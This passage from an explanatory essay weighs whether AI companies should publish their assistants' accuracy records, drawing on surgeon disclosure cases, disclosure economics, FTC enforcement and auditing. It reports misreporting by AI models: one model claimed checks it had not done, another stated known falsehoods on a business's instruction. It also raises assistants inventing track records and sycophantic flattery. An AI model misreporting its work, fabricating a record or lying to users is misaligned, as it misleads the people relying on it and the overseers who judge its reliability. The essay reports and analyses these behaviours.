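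Other courts disagreed. In *Whiteside v. Lukson* (1997), a Washington state court held that a surgeon didn't have to volunteer his inexperience with a new technique. It worried that doctors would next have to disclose their health, their finances and their medical school grades. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court went further in *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001). The patient had asked about her surgeon's experience, and he had apparently exaggerated it, but the court held that such facts were irrelevant to informed consent. The following year, the state's legislature made doctors liable for knowingly misrepresenting their experience.

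The dispute has mainly been about whether to volunteer a track record. Hardly anyone defends lying about one, and Pennsylvania changed its law within a year of a ruling that seemed to make such lying easier.

Clarke and Oakley's argument applies to AI advice when the choice of adviser matters. In Saturn's test, the gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 was 43 percentage points. Someone who asks the free model about inheritance tax would probably want to know that, just as a patient would want to know that a surgeon across town has half the death rate. The Washington court's worry applies less here because accuracy on tax is directly relevant to the decision, unlike medical school grades.

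Some of the best objections to surgeons disclosing their records are also weaker for AI. A surgeon may perform too few operations of one kind for the death rate to be meaningful, while a company can pool the answers its assistant gives to millions of users. New surgeons have no record, and if every patient insisted on an experienced surgeon, new ones could not gain experience. But a company can test a new model on thousands of old questions before any customer relies on it.

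However, publishing surgeons' results can change which patients they agree to treat. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. In 2003, the economists David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite found that surgeons and hospitals then began to favor healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. A company that publishes its assistant's accuracy rate might similarly train the assistant to turn away people with complicated taxes, who may have nobody else to ask.

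The analogy is also imperfect because a patient gives the surgeon permission to operate, whereas a person who gets advice still makes the decision herself. That weakens the case for a strict duty, but not by much if she can't evaluate the advice, just as a patient under anaesthetic can't judge the surgeon. Jain calls financial advice a "credence good", meaning that buyers often can't judge its quality even afterwards.

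Human financial advisers offer a closer comparison. American rules don't make them volunteer a score for their past advice, but if they advertise investment performance, they generally have to show results after fees and over set periods, so that they can't pick a lucky year. There are two replies to the objection that it's unfair to demand more of an AI company. One is that human advisers already need licences and can face discipline for bad advice. The other is that a company could measure its assistant on a topic once and tell millions of people the result, at little cost per person.

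A duty that covers only existing records would give companies a reason not to measure accuracy. The fairest version would require a company to measure it on topics where many people rely on the assistant and mistakes can do serious harm, such as tax, pensions and medicines. OpenAI's test on ordinary conversations shows that this is feasible for factual claims. The company wouldn't have to follow each user for years or score advice about relationships.

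### Misleading figures and bad news

Opponents of disclosure can fairly reply that a record might mislead people more than silence does, because of missing outcomes and small samples. A company could report Saturn's result, for example, as 43% of answers complete or, under the assumptions in the example above, as 90% of items correct, and most readers would draw opposite conclusions. But silence hasn't protected users from misleading figures, because they still see a headline that chatbots are wrong most of the time and a footnote that chatbots can make mistakes. A company that published its own rate could at least explain what it had counted, and outsiders could check the definition.

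Bad news can also hurt. Jain imagines Suzy, a 63-year-old retiree who claims Social Security on a chatbot's advice. The chatbot never asked about her husband, whose poor health might have made it better to wait. If she learns of the mistake ten years later, she may gain only regret. Similarly, hearing a death rate shortly before surgery could terrify a patient who needs the operation anyway.

The strength of this objection depends on timing. Americans can withdraw a Social Security claim within 12 months if they repay the benefits, so a warning after six months could still save Suzy money. A general record that she sees before she claims would be better still, because it reveals no personal mistake and leaves every option open. If the assistant told her that it often misses facts about spouses, she could supply them or call a planner. For irreversible decisions, a company could let users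 choose whether to hear how things turned out.

### The risk of an invented record

Perhaps the most awkward problem is that an assistant may lack data on its own record and may make one up. A language model writes its answer from what it learned in training and the text it is given. The training data may describe older models, and a memory of past chats usually contains the advice but not the result. If asked how often it has been right about someone's taxes, the assistant could easily produce a plausible number without any evidence for it.

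OpenAI acknowledges a similar failure on its help page, which warns that ChatGPT may make up an answer when someone asks whether it wrote a particular essay. That question is also about the assistant's own past, but it is simpler because answering it doesn't require knowing whether the essay was good.

Newer models seem better at admitting what they haven't done. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require a web search, along with a search tool that didn't work, and counted how often they failed to mention the problem. At the highest effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading reports, such as claims to have checked work that the model hadn't checked, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI didn't test how either model answers questions about its own track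 record.

A business that builds on another company's model could also ask for a false record. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to say things it knew were false more often than recent Claude models did, when it judged the harm to be low. A budgeting app might instruct its assistant to give an invented figure, such as that people who follow its tips save $500 a year. If the assistant treated this as harmless sales talk, it would give users a false record even if it was otherwise honest.

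Researchers could test for this fairly easily. They could give an assistant a history of 20 tax questions with no outcomes, ask how many of its answers were right, and count how often it gives a number. They could then supply a real record and check whether the assistant reports it accurately, including the number of unknown cases. In a third test, they could add an instruction from a business telling the assistant to exaggerate its record.

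In the safest design, the company would store the record in a database, and the app would display it beside the conversation with the dates, the model's name and the number of cases. The assistant could explain the figures but would not need to remember or calculate them. If the woman asked about tax and the company had scored only repairs and minor health questions, the assistant should tell her that it has no record on tax.

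## Commercial incentives for and against disclosure

A company that knows how often its assistant is right can keep the figure private. According to an argument economists call unravelling, this should not benefit the company, because good sellers disclose their quality first and others follow, until buyers assume that any seller who stays silent is among the worst.

### How silence gives a seller away

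Suppose four companies sell assistants that are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Users know the four figures but not which company each belongs to, and will pay more for a more accurate assistant. Lying is illegal, so each company can either publish its true figure or say nothing.

| Companies that have disclosed | Accuracy users expect of a silent company | Company with most to gain by disclosing next |
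|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | The 90% company |
| 90% | 70% | The 80% company |
| 90% and 80% | 65% | The 70% company |
| 90%, 80% and 70% | 60% | None |

By the last row, users can work out the worst company's accuracy even though it has said nothing.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the argument works even for a monopolist. He imagined a seller of closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six apples, a buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer should expect an empty box. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result, in which buyers assume that whatever a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

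If real markets worked like this, a law against lying would make mandatory disclosure unnecessary, because users would assume that any assistant without an accuracy figure was the worst on the market. But nearly all the Americans who get health information from chatbots call it helpful, so they evidently don't make that assumption.

### Where the argument breaks down

*Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), lists the conditions that unravelling requires. Quality must have a single dimension, sellers must know their own quality, and disclosure must cost nothing. Buyers must know what range of quality is on offer and draw the right conclusion from silence. The market for AI assistants probably meets none of these conditions. Quality probably has several dimensions, for example, because one assistant may be best on repairs and another on tax.

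Many companies don't know how accurate their assistants are. Suppose four companies have assistants that are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, and each company has a 50% chance of having measured this. A silent company may then be hiding a bad figure or may have no figure at all. If only the 90% and 80% companies publish their figures when they have them, users should expect a silent company's assistant to be right about 72% of the time. A company that knows its figure is 70% therefore does better to stay silent. An AI company can plausibly claim not to know its assistant's accuracy, since it seldom learns how the advice turned out.

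Buyers may not be suspicious enough when a seller discloses nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a simple game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the informed players' guesses about how they would react were accurate on average.

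The process can stop even if not all users are naive. If seven in ten users assume that a silent company is average (75%) and the rest assume the worst (60%), users on average expect 70.5%, and the 70% company again has no reason to publish. Users could become more suspicious if they found out what silent companies had been hiding, but they usually never do.

Sellers with high quality ratings sometimes choose not to disclose them too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while restaurants with slightly lower ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. A famous AI company might likewise rely on its reputation instead of publishing a track record. It may also hesitate to start publishing,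 because a company that reports 90% this quarter will face awkward questions if it stops when the figure falls to 84%.

The most serious obstacle may be that users expect too much of every assistant. If they believe that all four companies are right 95% of the time, even the company that is right 90% of the time would lower its standing by publishing its record. Dranove and Jin similarly explain that no cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have hurt demand for all cigarettes. Even the AI company with the best record could reasonably fear teaching the public that assistants make mistakes.

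When quality stays hidden, good companies also have less reason to improve. This is the "lemons problem", named after bad used cars. If users can't tell companies apart and pay them all the same, a company that spends an extra $10 per user on accuracy can't recover the money. Disclosure can help. In Erlei and colleagues' simulated AI market, accuracy scores steered people away from poor systems.

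### Bookmakers before compulsion

Australian bookmakers had years to offer good loss statements voluntarily. According to BETA, research by the Australian Institute of Family Studies found that only 16 of 29 online operators gave customers statements before the national rules took effect. Many were long lists of transactions, and their contents varied between operators. Of the few bettors who had used them, 77% found them useful to some extent.

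Unravelling could hardly have worked here, because no operator had good news to start it with. A loss statement shows the customer's results, and every bookmaker's customers lose on average. A bookmaker with better odds could advertise the odds instead.

The lists of transactions suggest how voluntary disclosure by AI companies could go wrong. A customer who placed 200 bets in a month could have worked out his loss from such a list, but few people would do the sums. An AI company could similarly let users download all their conversations and call this a complete record of its advice. The woman with the dishwasher would then have to grade 300 answers herself.

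### What each company stands to lose

Bookmakers earn what their customers lose, which is about $600 a year for the typical American bettor described earlier. If a statement reduced his betting by 7.6%, as the better design did in BETA's game, his bookmakers would earn about $45 less from him each year.

An AI company doesn't profit from wrong answers in this direct way, and what it would lose from an honest record depends on how it charges. Suppose the woman pays $20 a month. If she learns that the assistant is bad at tax and takes those questions to an accountant but keeps her subscription, the company loses nothing and saves the cost of answering. If she cancels, it loses $240 a year. A company that sold advertising beside its answers would lose a little with every question she took elsewhere, so it would have more reason to hide the assistant's weak subjects. But a good record could lead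 her to use the assistant more.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how an AI tool's errors affect the price people will pay to use it. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then saw a summary of the results, much like a small track record, and bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which earned them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

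| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try if the tool kept up its record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors reduced bids, but participants bid only six cents more for the best tool than for the worst, although the best was worth 20 cents more. Whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. Participants had to write the tool's instructions, so some may have doubted their own ability to get a good diagram from it. Whatever the reason, a company with these customers would lose little by admitting a high error rate and gain little by proving a low one.

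Jones and colleagues also found that a perfect record raised an AI's ratings only slightly. In their first experiment, people who learned the correct answers rated an AI's reliability at 4.1 out of 7 if it had always been right and 3.9 if it had been right half the time.

Some committed users hardly care about mistakes. In interviews for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a user named Rhonda said a chatbot had promised to make her investor presentation and then failed to. She kept using it, partly because it had earlier helped her leave a religious cult. Another user laughed off a made-up figure, saying "It isn't supposed to be reliable". Such users would probably stay if shown an honest error rate, though interviews can't show how many others would leave.

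### Users' taste for confidence and agreement

A company may have more to gain from making its assistant pleasant than from making it accurate. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated answers from a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily, about 9% higher in quality than answers from a non-sycophantic one. According to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the human ratings that developers use to train models can also favour answers that agree with the user, even when those answers are no more truthful.

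People still prefer sycophantic AI when they can compare it directly with alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them therefore knew that they were choosing company over usefulness, and would have had little interest in an accuracy figure.

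Expressing doubt can also reduce a company's sales. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Kim and colleagues added hedges to AI search answers. When the AI hedged in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", users' own answers became more accurate. Users also felt less confident in the AI's answer and less willing to act on it. These are the effects a hedge should have, and people judged the AI to be just as honest and competent as before. But for a company that earned a commission when users acted on its advice, the only visible effect would be lost sales.

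*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) addresses the objection that users prefer decisive answers and may see constant hedging as incompetence. It argues that an assistant can express doubt about only the uncertain part of an answer, such as one date or one line of code. A track record could be just as selective. For example, a warning could appear only beside tax questions, without affecting how people use the rest of the product.

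Tests for AI models can discourage honesty too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, argues that most tests reward guessing because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. A company that trained its model to admit ignorance would therefore rank lower.

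The paper's remedy is to announce a penalty for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when it is more than a fraction *t* sure, the penalty should be *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 75%, the penalty is three points, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. A published track record needs a similar rule, because if customers compared only the number of right answers, companies would have a commercial reason to make their assistants guess when unsure, including on medical and financial questions.

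### The price of admitting a mistake

Companies might worry most about telling users that a particular answer was wrong. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from Drew, from an expert bot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

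All three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs. People who heard the correction from Drew rated its trustworthiness 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups, and ratings of its expertise differed by a similar amount. One participant wrote that the correction had strengthened their trust.

Every participant in Sen and Lee's experiment learned the truth, so the experiment doesn't show whether admitting a mistake hurts a company when its customers would otherwise never find out. The result applies when the mistake is likely to come out anyway. Journalists, consumer groups and rival firms already test AI assistants and publish the failures, so a company may often do better to report the subjects its assistant handles badly before somebody else does.

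### Business customers, guarantees and insurance

A firm that uses an assistant to serve its customers has a much stronger reason to care about accuracy than a single user does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. If a bank handles a million questions a year, choosing an assistant that is right 95% of the time over one that is right 90% of the time would prevent 50,000 wrong answers. If each mistake costs $4 to correct, the more accurate assistant would save the bank $200,000 a year.

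Business customers can insist on evidence, or test each assistant on old questions whose answers they already know. They know what to ask for and treat a refusal as a bad sign. This makes unravelling, in which companies disclose one after another because buyers assume the worst of those that don't, more likely among business customers. Ordinary users benefit only if the figures become public or the company sells everyone the same model.

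A guarantee can partly substitute for a track record, because it costs a more accurate company less to offer. Suppose a wrong answer about tax costs a user $500 on average, and companies promise to refund the loss. The promise would cost $50 per answer for a company that is right 90% of the time and $200 for one that is right 60% of the time. Grossman showed that a buyer with a complete guarantee doesn't need to know the seller's quality, and should be suspicious of a seller who offers less.

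His argument requires that both sides can see whether the product failed and that the buyer can't cause the failure. Tax software meets these conditions fairly well. Its makers commonly promise to pay penalties caused by calculation errors, since a letter from the tax office reveals the error and the promise covers only the program's own arithmetic. The argument applies poorly to general advice, because a user who forgot to mention a second job could blame the assistant for the resulting tax bill, and nobody could say whether advice to change careers had failed. Dranove and Jin note that guarantees are rare in professional services for much the same reason, except among lawyers who charge only if they win.

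Insurance could push companies to measure how accurate their assistants are. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018. An insurer that pays when an assistant fails has to estimate how often it will fail, and it can charge more to a company that doesn't know its assistant's failure rate. The insurer has no particular reason to share its estimate with users, but they could roughly infer it if the company could afford to offer them a generous guarantee.

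A track record can help a challenger compete with a better-known rival. Dranove and Jin mention the common view that strong reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* helped Japanese carmakers break into the American market in the 1970s. Similarly, a small AI company that was unusually good at pension advice could publish its accuracy on pensions and invite the market leader to do the same. Voluntary disclosure is more likely to start this way than with a general record from the leader, but it would produce a patchwork in which every company publishes its accuracy on its best subject.

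### When disclosure is compulsory

A law could require disclosure where commercial incentives don't encourage it, but companies adapt to whatever is measured. The best evidence of this comes from the published death rates for heart bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. Early studies found that deaths after surgery fell sharply in New York. But the studies covered only patients who had the operation, so surgeons could have produced the same improvement by turning away the sickest. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they had begun accepting only healthier candidates because of the published figures.

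*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994, measuring prior illness by hospital stays and costs in the year before treatment. After the two states began publishing surgery results, their bypass patients were between 3.7% and 5.3% less ill than the trend in other states would predict. Heart attack patients, who arrive as emergencies and whom hospitals can't easily choose, showed no such change. The population had not become healthier, so the shift came from who got surgery.

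The number of bypass operations rose, but only among healthier patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and slightly more had another heart attack. The evidence on deaths was mixed. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which is a benefit of better information, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that publication did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

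New York and Pennsylvania adjusted their figures for how ill patients were. Surgeons still had a reason to avoid sicker patients, because they can see things about a patient that the database leaves out. Weak surgeons had a further motive to choose easy cases, since they perform almost as well as good surgeons on those and are harder to identify.

A company with a weak AI assistant could hide its weakness in the same way, by having the assistant decline hard questions. As described earlier, this raises the assistant's score, and it can lift that score above a better rival's. Suppose one assistant is right on 95% of easy questions and 75% of hard ones, while a worse one is right on 94% and 55%. If users ask equal numbers of each, their overall records are 85% and about 75%. If the worse assistant declines every hard question, its record rises to 94% and it appears to be the better one.

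The remedy is to count everyone who needed help, as the economists did. A record based on all the questions in a random sample would show that the worse assistant answered 47% correctly, got 3% wrong and declined 50%. This should be easier to enforce for AI than for surgery, because an examiner can ask every assistant the same thousand questions, while surgeons operate on different patients.

Other kinds of adaptation are harder to prevent. A company that must publish its accuracy on tax may neglect subjects that nobody measures. Companies can also raise their averages by improving service only for the majority. Dranove and Jin describe how ratings based on average customer scores could lead health insurers to improve routine prevention and spend little on cancer care, which matters greatly to a few people. If a law forces companies to publish every test they run, some may run fewer tests.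 A rule that specified the subjects and required a minimum number of cases would at least remove the incentive to test less.

### Punishing false figures

The unravelling argument assumes that sellers can't lie, so disclosure is worth little without enforcement. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, took action against Workado. The company sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. Independent testing on general text found 53% accuracy, about what a coin toss would achieve. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the tool to classify only academic writing but marketed it for checking all kinds of online content.

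The Commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, a note by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may still advertise how well its detector works if the claim isn't misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it at the time. The FTC explains that Workado must also keep that evidence, email customers about the case and report on its compliance for several years. The listed terms don't include a fine, but each later breach could cost the company up to $53,088.

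Such cases could also discourage honest figures. A company that publishes an accuracy figure of 85% risks an outside test finding 78%, while one that prints only "can make mistakes" takes no such risk. The risk is greater while the rules are vague. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), another law firm's note, observes that the standards of evidence for claims about AI performance are still developing. Cautious companies are the most likely to take that as a reason to publish no figures.

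Still, the gap between 98% and 53% is far from an honest disagreement over method, and the order does not punish a company for truthfully reporting a poor result. OpenAI published its error rates on real ChatGPT conversations the same month the order became final. Companies can also protect themselves by making narrower claims. "Right on 85% of 1,200 repair questions, July to September 2026" is easier to defend than "85% accurate", and more useful to the woman with the dishwasher. Regulators could help by publishing an approved method and promising not to pursue companies that follow it.

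Enforcement also helps honest companies compete. Chris Mufarrige, who headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it announced the case, said that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers. Without enforcement, a company that truthfully reports 90% accuracy looks worse than a competitor that falsely claims 98%.

### Who should compile the record

An AI company can compile the track record of its assistant's advice more cheaply than anyone else, because it already has the conversations and can follow up with users. But it also chooses which cases to include, how to define success and when to publish, and these choices can make the record look better than it is even if every number is accurate.

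An auditor can correct this only if it is independent of the company. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and many people blamed this arrangement for generous ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Dranove and Jin describe research in which ratings come out too high even when every agency is honest, because sellers shop around for the best rating. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and honest auditors' estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of three points. A company that hires three of them and publishes only the highest estimate will report about 82.5% on average.

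Competition between auditors doesn't reliably make audits stricter. Garages that test car emissions can attract customers by becoming known for easy passes, so many American motor vehicle departments send in test cars anonymously. Consumer groups avoid this conflict of interest because the companies they assess don't pay them. But they can only put their own questions to an assistant, as Which? did with 15 of them, and they can't see what ordinary users ask.

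A mandated format would let users compare companies' track records, because every company would have to cover the same subjects and period and treat declined questions and unknown outcomes the same way. It would also prevent companies from burying bad results in long lists of individual records. But it wouldn't ensure that the numbers were true, and Australia's experience shows that people may not read even a clear, compulsory statement. The law could also lock in the wrong measure for years, while assistants change every few months.

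These approaches work better together. American carmakers measure their own fuel economy and report it to the Environmental Protection Agency in a standard form. For AI advice, a regulator could set the format and assign each company an auditor, paid from a levy on the industry. The auditor would grade a random sample of conversations from users who had agreed to take part, and the regulator would secretly regrade some of them to check the auditor.

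The cost need not be high for a large company. If an expert charged $50 to grade an answer, grading the 3,000 answers in the specimen statement would cost $150,000 per model. A start-up might struggle to pay that, so the duty could apply only to companies above a certain number of users. Smaller companies could still join voluntarily to prove that they were better than the famous ones.
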